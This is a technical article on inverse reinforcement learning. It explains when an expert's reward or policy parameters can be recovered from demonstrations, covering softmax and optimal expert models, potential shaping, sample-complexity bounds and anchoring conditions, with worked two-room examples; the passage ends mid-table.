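# Recovering an expert's reward or policy parameters from demonstrations: identifiability, sample complexity and the cost of error

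## Demonstrations, rewards and parameters: the problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a decision maker wants from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. In IRL, the reward function is unknown, and the task is to infer it from recordings of an expert, assuming that the expert acts well according to that function. The standard formulation goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000.

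The reward function usually depends on a list of numbers, its parameters, such as the weights a driver puts on speed, comfort and distance from other cars. Demonstrations may or may not determine these numbers. If they do, the next questions are how many demonstrations a good estimate requires and how much someone loses by acting on a slightly wrong one. The answers depend heavily on how one models the expert.

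### Decision processes

The common framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a) for each step, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The transition probabilities are also called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

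A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. Some of the theory uses undiscounted rewards over episodes of a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H.

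The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

A policy's occupancy d(s, a) is the expected number of times it visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Its expected return is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with equal occupancies therefore have the same expected return under every reward function, including an unknown one.

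A demonstration is a single trajectory of states and actions, and n is the number of independent demonstrations. The recordings contain no rewards.

### Two models of the expert

The older model assumes the expert is exactly optimal. Such an expert always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), so the value function satisfies the Bellman equation V(s) = max_a Q(s, a). Unless actions tie, the expert takes the same action every time it visits a given state.

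Real records rarely look like the choices of an exactly optimal expert whose whole state is observed. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace the engine in each bus. If accumulated mileage were the whole state and Zurcher were exactly optimal, he would keep every engine below a single mileage threshold and replace every engine above it. But he replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, which no single threshold fits. The natural explanation is that Zurcher knew things about his buses that the records omit.

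The other model allows for such variation. A softmax expert chooses actions with probabilities

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β), summing over actions b,

where the temperature β sets how random the choices are. The Q in this formula has the same form as before, but the value inside it now satisfies the soft Bellman equation

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β).

The right-hand side is a smoothed maximum. As β approaches zero, it approaches the ordinary maximum and the expert becomes exactly optimal. As β grows, the expert's choices approach a uniform draw. Combining the two formulas gives β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the expert's choice probabilities directly measure how good each action is relative to the state's value, whereas an exactly optimal expert's choices show only which action is best.

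These equations can be derived in two ways. The machine-learning derivation assumes that the expert maximises expected discounted reward plus β times the entropy of the policy at each step, where entropy (−Σ π log π) measures how spread out the choices are. Maximum causal entropy IRL uses this model, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

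Econometricians studied this problem first, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In Rust's model, action a in state s yields r(s, a) plus a shock ε(a) that the decision maker sees but the researcher does not. The decision maker deterministically picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale β and mean zero, and they affect the future only through the choice of action, then the probability of choosing action a is exactly the softmax formula, and the expected value of the best option is exactly β log Σ exp(Q/β). The soft Bellman equation follows. Rust described his task as the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper.

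*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the correspondence in detail. The entropy bonus in the machine-learning version equals the average shock attached to the chosen action in the econometric version. The two versions differ only in how they interpret the randomness. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policies, and prefer to attribute the randomness to the observer's ignorance. Demonstrations alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because both imply the same choice probabilities.

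Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian IRL, a method from 2007, also uses a softmax, but applies it to the action values of an exactly optimal agent. The randomness in that model is an execution error that the agent does not anticipate when planning. "Softmax expert" below always means the version with the soft Bellman equation.

### A two-room example

A very small environment can illustrate most of what follows with numerical examples. It has two rooms, A and B, and in each the expert can stay or switch to the other. Moves always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The expert stays with probability 0.8 in room A and 0.5 in room B. The observer does not know the rewards.

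| Room | Action | Next room | Expert's probability | Discounted visits, starting in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0.8 | 6.03 |
| A | switch | B | 0.2 | 1.51 |
| B | stay | B | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| B | switch | A | 0.5 | 1.23 |

The last column is the occupancy (own calculation). For an expert who starts in A, the discounted visits to each room, d(A) and d(B), satisfy d(A) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 d(A) + 0.5 d(B)) and d(B) = 0.9 × (0.2 d(A) + 0.5 d(B)). The solution is d(A) = 7.53 and d(B) = 2.47. Multiplying each figure by the action probabilities in the table gives the occupancy for each action in that room. The total is 10, which is 1/(1 − 0.9).

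The softmax formula turns the probabilities into differences in action value. In room A, staying is worth log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.386, more than switching. In room B, the two actions are worth the same. An exactly optimal expert with that preference in room A would never leave it. An observer who assumes this expert is exactly optimal must therefore conclude from its occasional departures that it is indifferent in room A too, ignoring that it stays four times as often as it leaves.

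### Four things one might want to learn

"Learning from the expert" can mean any of four things, and a guarantee for one may not hold for the others.

The most modest aim is to predict the expert's actions. In the two-room example, the best guess is "stay" in A and either action in B. On average, this guess is wrong on one step in five in A and half the steps in B. Over a long run the expert spends five sevenths of the time in A, so the overall error rate is two in seven (own calculation). No predictor can do better, because the expert randomises.

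Estimating policy parameters means recovering the numbers that generate the choice probabilities. Here there are two: the log-odds of staying, 1.386 in A and 0 in B. An estimate of 3 for room A would not change any prediction, since "stay" remains the best guess, but it would badly understate how often the expert leaves. More generally, an estimate can predict the expert's most likely action correctly even when its parameters are wrong.

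Estimating reward parameters means recovering r itself, which in this environment is four numbers, one for each row of the table. The demonstrations supply only two log-odds, so many different rewards fit the same expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that a good fit to the policy does not by itself recover the reward.

Finally, the goal may be to earn what the expert earns. The imitation gap measures this as the expert's expected return minus the learner's. A learner who copies the expert's probabilities exactly has the expert's occupancy, and so the expert's return, without knowing the reward. A learner who starts in room A and acts on the best predictions instead stays there forever, so all 10 discounted visits fall on the first row of the table and none on room B. The two returns differ under almost every reward. The learner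 may even earn more than the expert, because a softmax expert gives up some reward for variety (or, on the econometric reading, for shocks that the reward function leaves out).

Careful work distinguishes between these targets. For example, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses one measure for how closely the learner's trajectories resemble the expert's and another for the distance between the estimated and true reward parameters.

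Two families of methods aim to imitate the expert without needing the true reward. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning. It requires neither access to the environment nor a model of its dynamics.

Moment matching looks for a policy whose average features (measured quantities such as speed or lane position) or visit frequencies match those in the demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, equal averages guarantee equal returns whatever the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) bases its method on this idea.

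### Why want the reward at all?

Ng and Russell gave a scientific and a practical reason to recover the reward, even if copying the policy is enough to earn the expert's return. The scientific reason is that a biologist or an economist may want to know what an animal or a person is optimising, which is the reward itself. On the practical side, they held that the reward, more than the policy, is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The reward may be a short statement of what matters, rather than a long list of what to do in each state, and one can use it to work out what to do when circumstances change.

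Tax policy is a good test of the practical argument. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little. A model that only reproduced purchases under the existing tax would give no basis for predicting what people would buy if the government cut the rate. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They also report the largest application of IRL they know of. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, and this improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

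The argument from transfer has a serious gap. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to work under another, even when the two are nearly the same. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and whether the learned reward transfers depends on which of them was chosen.

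### Function classes and sample sizes

When the state is a camera image, there are too many possible states to store a separate number for every state and action, as one can with two rooms. Function approximation means choosing the reward, policy or value function from a class indexed by parameters θ. In the simplest class, which is linear, r(s, a) is a weighted sum of known features and θ is the list of weights. At the other extreme, θ may be the weights of a neural network; the Google Maps model has 360 million parameters.

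A class is realisable, or well specified, if it contains the function that generated the data. It is easy to choose a class that fails this condition by accident. Suppose that an observer of the two rooms assumes that the reward depends only on the room the expert is in, and not on the action. Staying in A and switching from B both lead to A, so under such a reward the expert must head for A with the same probability from either room. The actual expert heads for A with probability 0.8 from A and 0.5 from B. No reward in the class produces this behaviour at any temperature above zero, so collecting more data cannot fix the mismatch (own calculation).

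For a realisable class, the remaining question is how much data is needed. A sample-complexity bound gives a number of demonstrations, N(ε, δ), at or above which the error of the estimate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the required accuracy, and δ allows for failure because demonstrations are random and an unlucky batch can mislead any method.

Take the simplest case, estimating the probability that the expert stays in room A from n demonstrations that all start there, using only the first action of each. The estimate is the fraction of first actions that are "stay". Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

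n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 738 demonstrations (own calculation, like the figures that follow). Halving ε to 0.025 raises the number to 2,952, while cutting δ by a factor of ten, to 0.005, raises it only to 1,199. In most of the bounds in this field, greater accuracy likewise requires many more additional demonstrations than greater confidence does.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on whether ε measures error in the probability or in the policy parameter. If the true probability is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.85, the error in the probability is 0.05, but the log-odds are 1.735 instead of 1.386, an error of about 0.35 in the policy parameter. Estimating the log-odds to within 0.05 requires a much more accurate estimate of the probability, and so many more than 738 demonstrations.

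## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Unlimited demonstrations would reveal the expert's exact choice probabilities, at least in the states the expert visits, but they would not reveal the reward, because different rewards can produce the same policy. A reward is identifiable if the expert's full policy and the dynamics determine it uniquely, which they never do without further assumptions. The problem is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching an optimal controller reveals the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises.

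### Rewards that fit an exactly optimal expert

Suppose the expert always takes the action π(s) in state s. This policy is optimal if no departure from it for a single step pays off:

r(s, π(s)) + γ E[V(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] for every state s and action a.

Here V is the value of the expert's own policy under r, and E averages over next states. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* used conditions of this kind to characterise all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state them for rewards that depend only on the state:

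(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, and P_π holds those under the expert's policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is V, which lists the value of each state under that policy. Because the reward depends only on the state, the inequality compares only the expected value of the next state under the expert's action and under a.

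The rewards that satisfy these inequalities form the feasible reward set. V is linear in the rewards, so the inequalities are linear too, and the average of two feasible rewards is also feasible.

Take an exactly optimal expert in the two-room example who always heads for room A, staying when in A and switching when in B. The inequalities become (own calculation)

r(A, switch) + 0.9 r(B, switch) ≤ 1.9 r(A, stay),

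r(B, stay) ≤ 0.1 r(B, switch) + 0.9 r(A, stay).

The first means that a round trip from A to B and back earns no more than two steps of staying in A. The second means that delaying the move from B to A by one step earns no more than moving at once. A reward of 1 for staying in A, 0.5 for staying in B and 0 for moving satisfies both. A reward of 0 for staying in A, 1 for leaving it, −1 for staying in B and −2 for returning to A also satisfies both. An expert with the second reward gives up an immediate gain every time it stays in A, because the penalty for returning is larger than that gain.

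Every feasible set contains the zero reward, since both sides of each inequality are then zero. It also contains every positive multiple of each member, since multiplying both sides by the same positive number preserves the inequality. Finally, it contains every shaped version of each member. Potential shaping takes any function Φ of the state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a].

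When moves are deterministic, as in the two rooms, the total extra reward along a trajectory is Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …, and every term except Φ(s₀) cancels. With random moves, the same holds on average. The total therefore depends only on where the expert starts. Every action value in state s changes by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

Ng, Harada and Russell studied this transformation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) as a way to give a learning agent extra rewards that speed up training without changing which policy is optimal. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With γ = 0.9, setting Φ to 10 in every state adds 1 to each reward.

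Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh compare rescaling a reward to counting in cents instead of dollars, and they treat four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 as having the same incentives as four with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The zero reward is harder to deal with, because an indifferent agent can behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with strong preferences. Amin and Singh conclude that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would have to misjudge some agents that do have preferences.

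Shaping and rescaling do not exhaust the feasible set. Rearranging the inequalities shows that every feasible reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a] − g(s, a),

where the shortfall g(s, a) is zero for the expert's action and zero or more for any other. Both V and the shortfalls of the other actions are free. The demonstrations rule out some regions of reward space, but they do not fix the value of a single reward, or even of a weighted sum of rewards.

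*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes to a reward that are sure to preserve optimal policies whatever the dynamics. Many more changes preserve them when the dynamics are fixed and known.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already identified the fact that many rewards explain the same policy as the key issue. It used linear programming to choose a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but there is no reason to expect the expert's true reward to maximise that separation.

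### Rewards that fit a softmax expert

A softmax expert reveals more, since β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing Q(s, a) as r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

Every reward that fits the policy must have this form, where V is that reward's soft value function. Cao and colleagues prove the converse, that for any function V of the state, the softmax expert whose reward r is defined by the formula has exactly the policy π.

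To see why, we can substitute r into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, β log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β). The terms in V(s′) cancel, which leaves β log Σ π(b | s) exp(V(s)/β). The probabilities sum to one, so this equals V(s) and the chosen V solves the equation. Cao and colleagues show that the equation has only one solution, so V is the value function for this reward, and the softmax formula gives π.

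The formula is the same as the one for the exactly optimal expert, except that −β log π(a | s) replaces the unknown shortfall g(s, a). If the temperature β is known, the policy determines the shortfalls, and only V remains free. The zero reward now fits only an expert who chooses uniformly at random, and doubling the reward generally changes the policy. If the temperature is also unknown, the reward's scale is free again, because multiplying r, V and β by the same positive number leaves π unchanged.

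With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward function consists of |S| × |A| numbers. The policy has only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. Knowing the policy therefore leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one per state, which are the values V(s). In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the reward function has 10,000 numbers, and a perfectly known policy leaves a 1,000-dimensional family of possible reward functions.

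Any two rewards in this family differ by potential shaping, because subtracting one reward's formula from the other's cancels β log π and leaves a shaping term whose Φ is the difference between the two value functions. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) use the result of Cao and colleagues to show that a change to the reward preserves a softmax expert's policy if and only if it is potential shaping.

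The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward β log π(a | s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that this reward already achieves the highest possible likelihood. One can therefore get a best-fitting "reward" by fitting a policy with behavioural cloning and multiplying its logarithm by β. So a good fit is very weak evidence that an IRL method has found what the expert wants.

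### Two rival rewards for the two rooms

The softmax expert in the two-room example stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Since there are two states, we can choose two values freely, V(A) and V(B). The table shows the resulting rewards for two choices of these values at temperature 1 (own calculation).

| Room | Action | Reward if V(A) = 0, V(B) = 0 | Reward if V(A) = 10, V(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
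| A | stay | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| A | switch | −1.61 | 8.39 |
| B | stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B | switch | −0.69 | −9.69 |

Under the first reward, the expert stays in A because staying gives a higher immediate reward than leaving, and future rewards don't affect the choice. Under the second, leaving A gives more than ten times the immediate reward of staying. The expert still usually stays, because leaving means giving up a room worth 10, and getting back in carries a penalty of 9.69.

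Both rewards give the same behaviour. With the first, the action values in A equal the immediate rewards, and they differ by 1.39. With the second, staying is worth 0.78 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.78 and switching is worth 8.39 + 0.9 × 0 = 8.39, so the difference is again 1.39. This is log 4, so the expert stays 80% of the time. In B, the second reward makes staying worth −0.69 and switching worth −9.69 + 9 = −0.69, so the expert is indifferent, as under the first reward.

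For every reward that fits the demonstrations, the immediate reward for staying in A minus the immediate reward for switching is 1.39 − 0.9 × (V(A) − V(B)). Switching therefore has the higher immediate reward whenever V(A) exceeds V(B) by at least 1.55. The demonstrations put no limit on that difference, so they don't determine which action in room A gives the expert the higher immediate reward.

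### What the demonstrations still determine

Under both rewards, going from A to B and back is worse than staying in A for two steps by 1.81. Under the first, the round trip earns −1.61 + 0.9 × (−0.69) = −2.23 and staying earns 1.9 × (−0.22) = −0.42. Under the second, the figures are −0.33 and 1.48. The difference is the same because shaping changes a path's return according to its start, end and length, and the two paths share all three. An exactly optimal expert who always heads for A reveals only that the round trip is no better than staying, while the softmax expert also reveals how much worse it is.

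Shaping also preserves the difference in value between any two policies starting from the same state s, because it adds Φ(s) to both values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that, with the dynamics and discount factor held fixed, every reward that fits a softmax expert gives the same difference in value between any two policies, even policies unlike the expert's.

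The next table gives expected returns from room A, counting rewards only and leaving out the entropy bonus (own calculation).

| Policy | Return, first reward | Return, second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | −2.23 | 7.77 |
| The expert's policy | −5.48 | 4.52 |
| Always switch | −11.75 | −1.75 |

Each return in the second column is 10 higher than the corresponding return in the first. With either reward, an observer would conclude that always staying earns 3.25 more than the expert's policy, which is the reward the expert gives up for variety. An observer who only wants a good policy for these two rooms can use either reward, or the logarithm of the expert's probabilities.

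The guarantee applies to comparisons between policies that start from the same state, not to comparisons between states. The expert's value is the same in both rooms under the first reward, but 10 higher in A under the second. No demonstration can therefore show whether the expert would rather start in A or B, or how much it would give up to be moved. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when the aim is to interpret the reward itself.

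It also fails to hold for an exactly optimal expert. The two feasible rewards given earlier for the expert who always heads for A rank two inferior policies in opposite orders. Starting in A, moving to B and staying there earns 4.5 under the first reward, while switching at every step earns 0. Under the second, the returns are −8 and −4.2 (own calculation). Both rewards have the same best policy, but someone who could not follow it would choose differently between these two alternatives depending on which reward they used.

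### How much ambiguity other data leave

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare demonstrations with other sources of information about a reward, assuming unlimited data of each kind. For each source, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same. A source with fewer such changes is less ambiguous.

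The table lists their main results. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, which adds another freedom for some sources. The table omits this freedom, which disappears for rewards of the form r(s, a).

| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Softmax expert's policy | Potential shaping |
| Softmax expert's trajectories | Potential shaping, and all rewards in places the expert cannot reach |
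| Optimal expert's policy, with all tied actions shown | Potential shaping, and the size of every positive shortfall |
| Optimal expert's trajectories | The same, and nearly all rewards in states the expert never visits |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in the starting states, and all rewards in unreachable places |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and all rewards in unreachable places |
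| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the scale of the reward |

The difference between a policy and its trajectories matters most when the expert is optimal. A softmax expert tries every action, so its trajectories eventually cover every state it can reach. An optimal expert who starts in room A and always stays there never visits room B, so the observer learns only that going to B is no better than staying in A.

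In a noisy comparison, a judge chooses between two pieces of behaviour with probabilities given by a softmax of their returns. Comparisons of fragments are so informative because a fragment can be as short as a single step, or even empty. If a judge with temperature 1 compares "switch from A" with doing nothing, they prefer the switch with probability 0.17 under the first rival reward and above 0.999 under the second (own calculation). A few such comparisons would distinguish two rewards that no demonstration can tell apart. Demonstrations never isolate a step in this way, because the expert chooses each action together with everything that follows from it.

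Noise in a judge's comparisons helps identify the reward because the error rate shows how much better one fragment is than another, whereas noiseless comparisons show only which is better. A softmax expert's demonstrations reveal more than an optimal expert's for the same reason. But this extra information depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of decision noise would not provide it.

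Skalse and colleagues also examine when this ambiguity matters. Demonstrations from either a softmax or an exactly optimal expert are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons of fragments are not always enough, because the order of the returns does not determine which gambles are worth taking when outcomes are random. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to require a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy in practice. A softmax expert's demonstrations meet this requirement because they determine every difference in value from a given starting state.

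### Why more demonstrations do not help

The probability of a recorded trajectory is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by π(a | s) and p(s′ | s, a). The reward affects this product only through π, so two rewards that produce the same policy give every possible data set the same probability. A Bayesian observer who starts out thinking one of these rewards twice as likely as the other will therefore still think so after any number of demonstrations.

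More demonstrations improve the estimate of the policy. Cao and colleagues note that counting how often the expert takes each action in each state gives an estimate that converges to the true probabilities, provided the expert keeps returning to every state. If the observer knows the probability of staying in A only to within 0.05, the reward for switching lies between −1.90 and −1.39 when V = 0 (own calculation), and more data narrow that interval towards −1.61. But setting V(A) to 10 instead of 0 raises that reward to 8.39, and no amount of data from this expert in these two rooms can rule out that value. Doing so requires other information, such as a known reward for one action in each state or demonstrations from an environment with different dynamics.

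## Conditions that make the reward parameters unique

Every reward that fits a softmax expert has the form β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a], and the demonstrations do not determine V. A condition that makes the reward unique must therefore determine V. An observer can restrict the class of rewards, assume part of the reward is already known, or watch experts with the same reward in different circumstances.

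### Linear rewards and the curvature matrix

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where θ is the vector of weights. Two weight vectors θ and θ′ produce the same behaviour if (θ − θ′) · φ(s, a) is a potential-shaping term. So the weights are unique if no nonzero weight vector makes the weighted sum a potential-shaping term.

A short list of features usually passes this test. In the earlier environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, reward space has 10,000 dimensions. Shaping covers 1,000 of these dimensions and 20 features span only 20, so the two rarely overlap by accident. A common exception is a feature that always equals 1, because it is a shaping term.

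Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test for linear rewards. Their estimation loss is the highest entropy-regularised return available under θ, minus the average reward that the recorded trajectories earn under θ. The second part is linear in θ, so all the curvature comes from the first. The curvature matrix, which holds the second derivatives of the loss, is

H(θ) = (1/β) Σ E[A(s, a) A(s, a)ᵀ], summing over the steps of an episode.

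The vector A(s, a) has one entry per feature, called the feature's advantage. It is calculated as if the feature were the reward, and measures how much more of the feature the expert collects in total by taking action a in state s than by following its usual policy from s. The expectation E is over the trajectories of a softmax expert with weights θ.

For any weight vector ξ, the quantity ξᵀH(θ)ξ is 1/β times the expected sum of squared advantages of the reward ξ · φ. It is zero exactly when this reward makes all actions equally good in every state the expert reaches, so adding such a reward cannot change the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that θ and θ′ give the same distribution over trajectories if and only if H(θ)(θ − θ′) = 0.

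They also prove that the null space is the same for every θ, so it is enough to compute H at θ = 0, where the softmax expert chooses uniformly at random. This requires only the features and the dynamics, so an observer can find out which weights are learnable before collecting any demonstrations.

Their theorem covers undiscounted episodes of fixed length. To apply it to the two-room example, we can replace the sum over steps with the discounted occupancy (own calculation). Take one feature that equals 1 for staying in A and another that equals 1 for staying in B, both zero otherwise. Weights of 0.95 and 0.43 reproduce the expert. Now add a third feature,

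1[s = A] − 0.9 Pr(s′ = A | s, a),

where 1[s = A] equals 1 in room A and 0 in room B. The feature equals 0.1 for staying in A, 1 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and −0.9 for returning to A. With a weight of zero on this feature, the curvature matrix is as follows.

| | Stay in A | Stay in B | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 5.36 | −2.46 | 0 |
| Stay in B | −2.46 | 2.07 | 0 |
| Third feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

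The block for the first two features has no null space, so the demonstrations determine their weights. The third row and column are zero because the third feature's discounted total is 1 from room A and 0 from room B, whatever the expert does. Staying in A gives 0.1 now and 0.9 × 1 later, while leaving gives 1 now and nothing later. An expert with a weight of 100 on this feature therefore behaves the same as one with a weight of 0, so no number of demonstrations can determine its weight.

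Someone could easily include a feature like this by mistake. In navigation, a natural measure of progress is the current distance to the destination minus the distance after the next step. If the later distance is multiplied by γ, this measure is a shaping term and its weight cannot be learned. The problem can also arise when no single feature is a shaping term but a weighted combination of features is. For example, if each of the four rows of the two-room table has its own feature, combining them with weights 0.1, 1, 0 and −0.9 gives the third feature above.

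### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another common restriction is that the reward depends on where the expert is and not on what it does there. The formula for r(s, a) must then give the same number for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b,

β log π(a | s) − β log π(b | s) = γ (E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b]).

Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits the expert exactly when some V solves all these equations. In that case, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when no non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action.

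The two-room expert fails the first condition because its probability of heading for A differs between the two rooms. If that probability were 0.8 in both rooms, the equations for both would give V(A) − V(B) = 1.386/0.9 = 1.54, and the reward in A would also exceed the reward in B by 1.54 (own calculation).

Cao and colleagues call two states linked if there is a state from which the expert can choose to move to either one, or if a chain of such choices connects them. When moves are deterministic, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The two rooms are linked because an expert in A can move to either one.

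The condition fails for a commuter who spends every day at one of several workplaces and every night at one of several homes. The commuter chooses among workplaces and among homes, but never between a workplace and a home. Raising the reward of every workplace by 5 would not change any decision, since the commuter spends every day at a workplace regardless. The demonstrations can show which workplace is best, but not whether the commuter prefers work to home.

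Fu, Luo and Levine proposed a similar condition in 2018. Cao and colleagues say it does not state the role of actions precisely and is too weak on some readings. For example, if the only action can lead to any state at random, every state is linked to every other, but the expert makes no choices, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. For random dynamics, Cao and colleagues add the sufficient condition that each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

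### Fixing part of the reward in each state

A normalisation, or anchor, keeps the reward class general and assumes that part of the reward is known. Economists often assume that one action, such as doing nothing, earns zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this idea. The observer picks a reference policy μ(a | s), which need not resemble the expert's, and assumes that its average reward in each state is a known number g(s):

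Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s) for every state s.

Assuming that one action has zero reward is the special case where μ always picks that action and g is zero. The reference action may also differ from state to state. If μ is uniform, the condition fixes the unweighted average reward in each state.

To see why this condition leaves only one reward, we can average the general formula for r(s, a) over the actions of μ and set the result equal to g(s). Rearranging gives

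V(s) = g(s) − β Σ μ(a | s) log π(a | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, μ].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the value of following μ when the reward for action a in state s is g(s) − β log π(a | s). A fixed policy has exactly one value function when γ is below 1, so the equation has exactly one solution, and V determines the reward. The argument fails for an exactly optimal expert because unknown shortfalls replace −β log π.

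The next table shows two anchors for the two-room example (own calculation).

| | Staying earns 0 | Switching earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in A | 0 | 0.95 |
| Reward for switching in A | −5.62 | 0 |
| Reward for staying in B | 0 | 0.43 |
| Reward for switching in B | 4.23 | 0 |
| V(A) | 2.23 | 11.75 |
| V(B) | 6.93 | 11.27 |

With the first anchor, V(A) = −log 0.8 + 0.9 V(A), so V(A) = 0.223/0.1 = 2.23. The same calculation in B gives V(B) = 6.93. The reward for switching in A is then log 0.2 + 2.23 − 0.9 × 6.93 = −5.62.

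The two anchors imply different preferences for the expert. In room B, switching earns more than staying under the first anchor and less under the second. The expert's preferred starting room also changes, because B is worth 4.70 more than A under the first anchor but 0.48 less under the second. Both fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the data cannot show which, if either, is right.

Anchoring an action's reward at zero in every state is a much stronger assumption than choosing a zero point for the reward scale, because it fixes one number per state instead of one for the whole environment. If staying earns 0, a step spent staying in A is exactly as rewarding as a step spent staying in B. This may be reasonable for a customer who buys nothing, but it would be strange for a patient who goes untreated, because the patient's condition matters a great deal.

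Outside data can sometimes supply the normalisation. Suppose a second data set records the states and outcomes, but not the treatments, of patients the same doctors treated. If outcomes measure the reward, the average outcome in each state is the average reward under the doctors' policy. One can then set μ to that policy and g(s) to that average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes this normalisation, which replaces an assumption about one treatment with a measurement but still requires the outcome to capture everything the doctors care about.

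### A second discount factor or environment

The two anchored rewards give the same behaviour only at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose another expert has the same reward and temperature but a discount factor of 0.5. The next table gives the probability of staying in each room (own calculation).

| Reward | A, γ = 0.9 | B, γ = 0.9 | A, γ = 0.5 | B, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
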